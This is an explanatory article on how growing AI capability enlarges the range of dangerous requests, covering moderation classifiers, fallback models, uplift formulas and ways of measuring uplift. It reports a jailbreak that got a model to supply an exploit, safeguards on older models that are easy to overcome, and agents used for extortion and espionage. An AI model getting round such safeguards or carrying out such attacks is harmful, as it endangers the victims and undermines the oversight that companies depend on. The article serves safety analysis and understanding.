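# How more capable AI models widen the range of harmful requests, and how content moderation keeps up

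## What makes a request to an AI model unsafe

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude take requests in ordinary language and can respond with text, a computer program, or the result of hours of work with other software. The companies that run these models do not let them fulfil every request. Content moderation covers the rules about which requests a model should fulfil and the systems that enforce those rules.

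Moderation began with material that people posted online, which a moderator could judge as it stood, but the harm from a request to a model depends partly on how good the answer is. If someone asks a weak model for a program to break into a bank's servers, the code it returns does not run, and nobody is worse off. A strong enough model may return working code for the same request, worded the same way.

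### Two kinds of moderation

Some content is objectionable regardless of how capable the model behind it is. A badly written threat to a neighbour is still a threat, and sexual content involving minors is unacceptable at any level of quality. Filters for this sort of material work from a fixed list. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free filter that developers can build into their products, lists thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence. For each category, the filter returns a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the text or image belongs there. In the guide's example, a single frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and is flagged. A model's refusal can also be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing. These results make sense for a filter that detects what a text or image is about, but they don't measure whether anyone could use it to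 hurt somebody.

Other requests are dangerous only if the answer works. An exploit (a program that uses a flaw in software to get past its defences) is useless to an attacker unless it runs. A laboratory protocol for growing a virus may fail after weeks of work if one step is wrong. The risk from these requests therefore rises with the model's skill. In a test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security lab Irregular gave two OpenAI models 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and the newer GPT-6 Astra solved 86. A filter based only on the wording of the challenges would have treated both models the same.

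Anthropic built the same idea into Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. When a filter flags a request about hacking, for example, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, in a process called fallback. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That can be true only of the harder requests, since Anthropic also describes Opus 4.8 as highly capable. Still, fallback makes sense only if a request's danger depends on the model answering it as well as on its wording.

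The division is imperfect. OpenAI's list has an "illicit" category for advice on committing crimes, such as "how to shoplift", and the filter flags this advice whether or not it would work. But the number of requests that become dangerous when a model gives a working answer varies from model to model, unlike the number of ways to write a threat. A model's unsafe request space is the set of requests it could fulfil in a way that materially adds to someone's ability to cause harm.

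The fixed lists are the older approach. Websites once relied on people to read posts and remove those that broke the rules, and automated filters later took over some of this work. OpenAI opened its filter to outside developers in 2022. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI announced a replacement that could read images as well as text, and said that such systems ease the work of human moderators. The filter is still in use, but its list has no separate category for cyberattacks or biological weapons. From 2025, developers added filters for severe misuse. Anthropic's filters long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific tasks, and it sent most requests about biology and chemistry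 to Opus 4.8.

### Uplift, baseline and dual use

Whether an answer "materially adds" to someone's power to do harm depends on the baseline, which is what that person could already do with the other tools and information open to them, including other available models. Uplift is how much more harm the person could do with the model. If a burglar can already watch a video on picking a common padlock, a model that repeats the video's steps provides no uplift. A model that works out how to open a particular safe from a photograph may provide a good deal of uplift. If someone then publishes a video on opening that safe, the baseline rises and the model's advice adds little.

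When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described uplift as help towards serious harm that a malicious person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. Read strictly, this excludes help for an attacker who already knows how to do the work but wants to do it faster. Yet Anthropic warned in the same announcement that models of this class can make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, and OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack requires. A definition of uplift that counts only new information is too narrow for what both companies are trying to prevent.

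Dual use describes knowledge or work that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, the skill a programmer uses to find and repair a security flaw also lets an attacker find and exploit it. In biology, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, on a virus that gene therapies use as a carrier. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Models of this class did better than sophisticated software dedicated to protein tasks, without specific training for the job. This ability is useful to a company developing a therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and the wording of a request may not reveal which the user intends.

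### The path of a request

A deployed model operates alongside several safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit harmful use. Suppose a user pastes a mail server's code into GPT-6 Astra and asks for a program that breaks into the server.

The usage policy is the company's written statement of what users may and may not do. OpenAI's policy, for example, prohibits malicious activity in cybersecurity and biology. The policy applies before the user types anything, but it depends on the later steps for enforcement.

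The next step is a check on the input by a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those in a restricted category. It works quickly, without information about who sent a request or why. Astra's first classifier sorts only by topic, passing messages that touch on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a second model, which reasons about the content more carefully. It would almost certainly pass on the mail-server request. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, it moves to Opus 4.8, and the user is notified of the switch.

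Developers also train the model itself to refuse requests that their policies disallow. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together, for example when someone uses a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, so two people can send the same request and get different replies.

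Suppose the model agrees and starts writing the program. The check on the output runs as the answer appears. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI monitors patterns of activity inside the model, and the system pauses the text if these suggest that harmful content is coming. A separate check then examines the content. If it confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer; otherwise, the text resumes. The second-tier model also compares answers with a list of threats and blocks any answer that falls in the high-risk part.

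Some misuse becomes visible only later, across many conversations. OpenAI can send accounts that reach set risk levels to a deeper automated review, and in certain cases a person also reviews them. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, tighten its restrictions or, in the more worrying cases, ban it. Anthropic introduced a rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, in part to find attacks that span many requests and harmless requests that the filters had caught by mistake.

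Such a mistake is a false positive, a harmless request that the safeguards block, like the belt buckle that sets off the metal detector. A false negative is a harmful request that they let through, like a ceramic knife that the detector cannot sense. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio measured both for Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI published the results. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, so its false negative rate was about 17% and its false positive rate about 5%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, were about 34% and 1%. Astra therefore let through about half as many harmful requests as Sol but blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones. These rates do not measure how dangerous the false negatives were, and SecureBio had noted in its earlier test of Sol that the answers that get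 through can differ a lot in risk.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Astra

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the large-scale use of a model's answers to train a competing model). Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity filters lifted and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters cautiously and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In its own tests, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade them.

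Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, requiring Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026), a report by Amazon researchers prompted the controls. The researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit.

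Anthropic replied that the technique had not exposed any hacking ability unique to models of this class. If that is right, a safeguard failed but attackers gained little, because they could have got similar help from a weaker model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It still added a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day.

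OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The company had said on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability, and it confirmed that rating on September 1. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach that level under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step.

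The evidence for the rating came largely from OpenAI's own assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular tested the model separately and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both results can be true because the targets differed, but they leave some doubt about how widely Astra can succeed against the best-defended systems.

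Astra's usefulness to an attacker also depends heavily on which safeguards are on. A proof-of-concept exploit is a program that demonstrates that a flaw is real. OpenAI found that the model completed 2.4% of requests for one under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders.

Both companies have since released successors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and they again share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In most Claude applications, requests that the cybersecurity safeguards flag still go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*), even though the company now offers the newer Opus 5.5. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, together with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday use (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra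 and Sol AI models*, 2026).

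## How greater capability makes more requests dangerous

Whether a request belongs to a model's unsafe request space depends on the request, the model, the baseline and the person asking. A formula makes it easier to see the effect of changing only one of these.

Call the request $r$, the model $m$, the baseline $b$ and the user $u$. Let $H$ be the harm the user causes over some fixed period, such as a year. Nobody knows $H$ in advance, so the formula uses its expected value, which is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The gain $G$ is the expected harm when the user has the model's answer, minus the expected harm when the user has only the baseline:

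$$G(r,m,b,u) = E[H \mid r,m,b,u] - E[H \mid b,u]$$

This is uplift written as a number. The unsafe request space $S$ contains every request whose gain exceeds a tolerance $t$:

$$S(m,b,u) = \{\, r : G(r,m,b,u) > t \,\}$$

Someone has to choose the tolerance $t$, because no measurement determines it. A tolerance of zero would classify requests to correct spelling as dangerous, because a fraudster's letter is slightly more convincing without mistakes.

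In a made-up example, a burglar photographs a safe holding €10,000 and asks a model how to open it. The period is one night and the tolerance is €500.

| Who asks, and with what | Expected loss without the model | Expected loss with the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, strong model | €200 | €3,000 | €2,800 |
| Novice, weaker model | €200 | €500 | €300 |
| Novice, strong model, after someone posts a video about this safe | €2,800 | €3,000 | €200 |
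| Locksmith, one safe a night either way | €9,500 | €9,500 | €0 |
| Locksmith, four safes a night with the model | €9,500 | €38,000 | €28,500 |

The strong model raises the novice's chance of success from 2% to 30%, which puts the request in the unsafe space. The weaker model raises it only to 5%, so the request stays outside it. Once the video is out, the novice succeeds 28% of the time without any model, so the request leaves the unsafe space. A crooked locksmith opens 95% of safes unaided and learns nothing from the answer. But if the model cuts the work from a whole night to two hours, the locksmith's gain is about ten times the novice's. $H$ captures this acceleration only if it covers a period of time instead of a single attempt.

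Expected harm also explains why small amounts of help matter so much in biology. If an epidemic would kill a million people, an answer that raises its probability by one in a million adds one expected death.

A better model widens the range of dangerous requests as long as it is at least as useful as the old model for every request. The gain from each request then never falls, so requests already above the tolerance stay above it. Real models improve unevenly, and the gain from a few requests may fall.

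A better baseline shrinks a model's unsafe request space only if the new tool can replace the model. Some tools make the model more useful instead. One example is a harness, which is software that guides a model through a long task, manages its memory and determines when a human should step in. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that a sophisticated harness can turn even an older open model, which anyone can download, into a powerful hacking tool. So a model's unsafe request space can grow after its release, without any change to the model, if someone else publishes a good harness.

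Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in 2024 that AI would give uneven help to attackers, who range from highly capable states to less-skilled hackers for hire. Novices don't always gain the most. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks gives its top score for capability gain to answers that match an expert's work or significantly speed up experts. The score is lower if only some of the answers work and it takes an expert to tell which, because the attacker must then supply the expert judgement.

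### Six routes of growth

Greater capability makes more requests dangerous most directly because the model's answers start to work. A weak model transcribing a handwritten recipe gets the quantities wrong and the cake fails, while a stronger one reads them correctly. In hacking, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models recently solved the hardest practice range that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, although the institute had planted no flaw for them to find.

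Stronger models also connect steps that users once had to connect themselves. Someone organising a village fair could get an older model to draft a poster, then a budget, then a letter to the council, but had to notice that the budget left out the marquee on the poster. A model that handles the whole job catches the omission itself. Because errors compound across steps, a modest improvement in reliability at each step can turn a request that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. On a ten-step job, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 60% of the time.

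Greater capability also matters when an attack needs several skills. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a review of past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. Each required finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. If a model lacks one of these skills, a skilled person has to supply it.

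A more capable model can also make more requests dangerous by helping people with less skill. An experienced baker can follow a terse recipe, but a beginner needs someone to explain why the dough is sticky. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned that models could help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats, and could also assist highly skilled people. Both groups still need a laboratory and sensitive materials, which OpenAI called a barrier, though not an absolute one. Because of that barrier, the model helps them less than the quality of its advice alone would suggest.

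Hacking has fewer physical barriers. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, an extortion attack that an AI agent carried out. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig said that someone with no hacking skills could do the same. However, the agent may have invented the bitcoin address it gave, and it scrambled the victim's data irreversibly, so the victim had little reason to pay. A novice would be less likely than an expert to notice either mistake.

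Fluency in foreign languages is another capability that attackers can use. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes part of the country's recent rise in cyberattacks to AI that lets overseas attackers work in Japanese. The language barrier used to make Japanese companies difficult targets.

Models can now act through tools as well as give advice. An agent with access to a computer can finish a tedious task, such as sorting ten years of photographs, that a user might abandon if given only instructions. Harmful plans also fail because people get bored, make mistakes or lose their nerve, and an agent makes some of those failures less likely. Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking* describes an espionage campaign that relied on Anthropic's coding agent to look for flaws and collect passwords. Agents can do more of the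 work in hacking than in biology, because hacking takes place entirely on computers, while biology still requires a person to do the lab work.

Lower cost matters even if the model can do nothing new. In a laboratory test by the Dutch cybersecurity agency, an AI hacking tool called ARTEX took over an outdated server running GitLab, a program for storing and sharing code, in 35 minutes and for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). A human expert might well have done the same, since the software was outdated. But at €2 a server, an attacker could try a thousand servers for €2,000, an amount that would pay for little of an expert's time.

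Finally, a model that gains a new medium, such as speech, can fulfil requests that earlier models could not. It can read a bedtime story in the voice of a cartoon bear, but it can also imitate a company's finance director saying "please pay this today". *The AI Enabled Threat Landscape*, a paper from the security company LevelBlue, warns that criminals use fake voice messages and video calls of executives and relatives to get people to transfer money. The words in such a request can be ordinary because the harm comes from whose voice is imitated, so the text alone gives a filter little evidence of the fraud.

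Fraud also benefits from the other routes, since a scammer who writes to more people, in better language and at lower cost, will find more victims. According to Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*, the NCSC considers it highly likely that AI will increase the efficiency and scale of social engineering, which means manipulating people into handing over money or access.

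### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free program that much other software uses to record its activity. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Anthropic uses it to illustrate the draft scale for jailbreaks. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would score high for capability gain, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool or model could find it then. A jailbreak that got a present-day model to find it would score zero, because the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, so the scores differ only because $b$ has changed.

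A model adds nothing to finding a flaw that is already public. A scanner can tell an attacker which servers still have the flaw, but the attacker must still break into each one, look around and take something valuable. If a model does that work cheaply, it may help the attacker a lot, even though the flaw is years old. Public knowledge improves one part of what attackers can do without a model much faster than it increases the supply of skilled labour.

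The baseline also includes other models. If two companies offer equally capable models, each model's gain is close to zero, because anyone whom one company turns away can use the other. Yet withdrawing both might prevent a good deal of harm. Anthropic applies this kind of comparison to Fable 5. Its filters are meant to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and Anthropic would rather allow the search if many models could do it. That is reasonable for a single company, because its refusal would hinder defenders and barely affect attackers. But if every company reasons this way, each will relax its limits as the others catch up, and none will account for the gain from the whole group of models.

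### The record of ratings

OpenAI's ratings under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, roughly show how $m$ has changed. In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology and was preparing safeguards for them. Its o3 model was still below that level. By November, OpenAI was treating its recent models as High in biology, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. It rated that model below High in cybersecurity, but expected models to reach that level soon.

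On February 5, 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the High rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of the tests it uses for the skills behind severe attacks. Two of the scores had barely changed. The model matched its predecessor on hacking puzzles and scored 90% on a test of consistency, up from 87%. If a model needs every skill at once and is just short on one, a small improvement can change its rating.

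The Critical rating for Astra followed on September 1, less than seven months after the first High rating in cybersecurity. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. OpenAI has concluded that Astra does not need a person at each step. That makes the forecast much less reassuring, though it could still prove right about real attacks, since OpenAI's evidence comes from tests.

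These dates record OpenAI's judgements about its own models. A precautionary rating can come before the ability it describes, so the time between the High and Critical ratings may not show how fast the models improved.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September 22, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for some months, but observers had seen no comparable rise in cyberattacks. On November 24, however, three NCSC officials described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September, with effects ranging from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

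The officials blamed frameworks that security professionals had built for red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Criminals now combine these frameworks with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers. Johnson reports that, according to the officials, this had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Organisations could have fixed most of them earlier, and often still can.

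Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", but that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible if the uplift means that attackers can work faster. A typical attacker could already have used each tool by hand, but could not have searched every system a company exposes to the internet, learned immediately from each failure and continued all night for a few euros. Attackers can now find an unprotected entry point in minutes that might have gone unnoticed for years.

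Many of these attackers did not need the most capable models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that the groups he follows use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. The autumn attacks therefore show that models well behind the best ones were already enough to speed up ordinary hacking, but give little evidence of how much harm Astra or Fable 5 could do without their safeguards.

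Companies in Japan must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 303 in September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number may be higher.

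It is less clear how much of this AI caused. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools. There can also be more reports than attacks, because a single break-in at a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. Jiji Press' *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an extreme case from November, in which one attack on a service called KARTE led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. Companies report a breach when they discover it, so some of the October reports may concern older break-ins that worried managers found when they checked for breaches.

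A Reuters survey of 16 security companies found a smaller rise, with breaches up 30% to 100% on the year before. Some of the companies said they were turning away clients, though not all agreed that the industry was struggling (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). Security companies profit from alarm about attacks, and 16 is a small sample, but their figures, the NCSC's account and the Japanese reports all point to an increase. Japan's steeper rise would also fit the argument about language, since attackers there had more to gain from a tool that could read and write for them.

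### Whether defenders gain as much

Hacking skills help defenders as well as attackers, so greater capability might leave everyone no worse off. There is good evidence that defenders benefit. The project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic points to a long-held view in the security community that defenders gain more from reports of flaws than attackers do, because the reports tell them what to fix.

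In the formula, a repair lowers the expected harm both with and without the model. Once everyone has installed it, fulfilling an attacker's request to exploit that flaw adds no expected harm. Until then, the request is as dangerous as before, however many defenders use the same model elsewhere. Defenders benefit from having their own requests fulfilled, which is a reason to fulfil those requests but not the attacker's.

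The objection is stronger when a filter can't tell who is asking. If 99 of every 100 people who ask a model to look for flaws in a mail program want to repair it, blocking the request stops one attacker and hinders 99 repairs. A company has to weigh the average increase in harm from answering everyone who sends the request against the good that most of them would do. The balance may well favour answering requests to find flaws, but it almost certainly doesn't favour answering requests to write ransomware, because defenders have little use for the result.

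David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks would probably increase as a result. One reason is that defenders have to keep their systems running, while an attacker who crashes a server can move on to another. Johnson mentions outages in the United States that seem to have been caused partly by the rush to install fixes for flaws that AI had found.

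The NCSC's finding that good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw is encouraging because defences exist, but it also means that many organisations had not put them in place. A model that finds more flaws does not by itself change that. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that fuels fires. On that view, organisations that fix their old weaknesses may end up more secure than before.

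Outside computing, defences can be slower to deploy than a software patch, or less reliable. OpenAI expects models to help design better vaccines, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute them, which takes far longer than sending out a software update. Fraud has no equivalent of a patch. A bank can add a check before it releases a large payment, but a customer who has just heard what sounded like their daughter asking for money may persuade the bank to release it anyway.

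## How added harm is measured

Researchers can't directly measure how much a model's dangerous answers help people cause harm, because they would have to give people the model and wait to see whether anyone used it to cause harm, such as an epidemic. They instead use safer tests, which include exam questions, attacks on software in a closed test environment, plans that nobody carries out, and laboratory work on harmless viruses. Each test leaves out some of the steps between a request and real harm.

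### What to count

Suppose one group of people has a model and another has only the internet. Let $p_M$ be the share who succeed at a task with the model, and $p_B$ the share who succeed at the baseline. The simplest measures of uplift are the difference and the ratio:

$$D = p_M - p_B, \qquad U = \frac{p_M}{p_B}$$

If a model raises the share of people who can bake a soufflé from 2% to 4%, the difference is two percentage points and the ratio is 2. A rise from 40% to 42% gives the same difference but a ratio of 1.05. The difference gives the number of extra soufflés to expect from a thousand attempts. The ratio is easier to compare across tasks, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as the main measure.

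The ratio becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, it can also occur by chance. If 2% of people could do the task unaided, a comparison group of ten would contain no successes about 82% of the time.

Both measures miss the benefit to someone who would have succeeded anyway, such as the crooked locksmith. The right measure for that person is the time saved.

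Many trials report average scores because few people succeed outright. These scores can overstate the danger, because a plan with 20 essential steps fails whether 8 or 16 of them are right. They can also understate it. Suppose 2,000 people each plan a burglary, half of them with a model. Experts score the plans out of 100, and only a plan that scores at least 80 would work. The model raises ten plans from 40 to 90 and makes no difference to the other 990. The average score of the people using the model rises by only half a point, even though ten more plans would work.

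| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 40 | 40.5 |
| Plans that would work | 10 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |

The average rises by only about 1%, but twice as many burglaries would succeed, so some researchers set a danger threshold in advance and count how many people cross it. Detecting a change in rare successes takes a very large trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, a trial would need roughly 2,300 people in each group, but trials of dangerous skills usually have between ten and a few hundred people in total.

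### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models. In the simplest kind, experts write questions with known answers, the model answers them, and software marks the results. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Experts averaged about 22% on the version of the test that Anthropic uses, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, scored 58%.

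These tests are cheap and quick to repeat, so they are useful for tracking progress from one model to the next. They show what a model can answer when an expert writes the question, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

Small differences in score mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the virology test, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their ranking.

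### Task benchmarks for agents

An agent can be tested on tasks as well as questions. The tester gives it a computer, some tools, a goal and a limit on time or steps, and a program checks whether it reached the goal. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses these challenges to estimate how much a model would help a human attacker, since they exercise the separate skills that an attack needs. But the test includes no human attacker and no comparison group, so the paper infers the uplift from what the model can do alone. That inference is more reliable for hacking than for biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work.

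ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the repair, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It can earn up to 16 flags for steps that range from triggering the flaw to running code of its choice. This partial credit distinguishes a model that can only crash the program from one that nearly has a usable attack.

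Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench 410 times with its safeguards off, and 222 of the runs, or 54%, produced a full exploit. In half of the runs, the software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. That raised its average from 11.80 flags to 12.61. A user could do the same by typing "keep going", so a test that counts only a model's first attempt may underestimate what people can get from it.

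OpenAI's Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the problems or their solutions during training. It therefore built an internal set of 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently, between June and August 2026. On this set, Astra achieved full exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text, which makes each attempt cheaper.

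Astra also found and exploited two flaws in V8 that nobody had reported. It couldn't have memorised a published solution to those, so finding them is better evidence of skill than the perfect score. The expert-led tests then gave Astra even less help. It had to find its own flaws before it could break out of the hardened browser and take over the operating system.

Together, these results make memorisation an unlikely explanation for Astra's ability. They don't measure how many more attacks a particular group of criminals could carry out with the model, because no group attempted the same work without it. OpenAI's benchmark results are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so they reflect what vetted defenders can use rather than what an ordinary account would get.

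### Expert probing

Expert probing can reveal weaknesses that only become visible when a specialist spends hours with a model. The company usually provides a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. The specialists pursue a harmful scenario with it and rate its help on a fixed scale. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could offer. More than a dozen experts tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and their median rating was 2, for specific help that saves an expert meaningful time.

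The experts also found faults that a quiz might have missed, any of which could waste weeks of a novice's time. The model proposed elaborate designs when simple ones would work, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and built on a user's bad idea without pointing out the problem.

Ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may overrate its help outside their own field because they don't recognise the errors.

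People can also feel helped without producing anything that works. When Anthropic asked five teams of non-experts to plan a biological catastrophe using Mythos 5, the teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

### Trials with a comparison group

In a controlled trial, researchers recruit people with similar skills and assign them at random to work with or without the model. Everyone gets the same task and time limit, and the graders don't know who had the model. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

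Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should test people using models much more often, because the harm comes from a person and a model working together. Benchmarks test the model alone, and expert probing often ends once the model has produced something harmful, without testing whether a user could act on it. They want studies to compare at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model by itself, and people with the model. Testing the model by itself shows whether the people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers.

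Vaccaro and colleagues also want stricter standards for claiming that a model is safe. A trial can fail to find a statistically significant result, one that chance alone would rarely produce, just because the trial is small. They therefore want safety claims to require an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters.

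Their example of such an effect, a ratio of 5, seems high for biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in laboratory skill with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A trial designed to detect only a fivefold uplift could miss a smaller but still serious one.

### Trials of planning

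Anthropic said it ran trials in which people plan to acquire a biological weapon because a quiz doesn't involve real people, and because the fair comparison for AI is the most accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

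Vaccaro and colleagues collected the results of these and earlier trials. The ratios compare average scores, not successful attacks.

| Trial | Ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, a research institute: 15 teams plan biological attacks | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI: 100 people research biological threats | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic: acquisition plans with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | Yes |
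| Anthropic, later trial: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | No |
| Anthropic, later trial: Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| Anthropic, later trial: Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |

Better models probably explain part of the rise, since RAND tested models from the summer of 2023. But the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in the other. With groups of about ten people, a few unusually able or careless participants can change the result that much.

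Anthropic later gave biologists with doctorates a harder task, writing a complete laboratory protocol for making a virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who worked with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who worked with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody in the group produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Mythos Preview therefore provided uplift as measured by scores, but not as measured by the number of working protocols.

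The model also worked on the task by itself five times and averaged 4.0 critical failures. The biologists seem to have added little to what it could do alone. Vaccaro's third condition is meant to reveal such cases.

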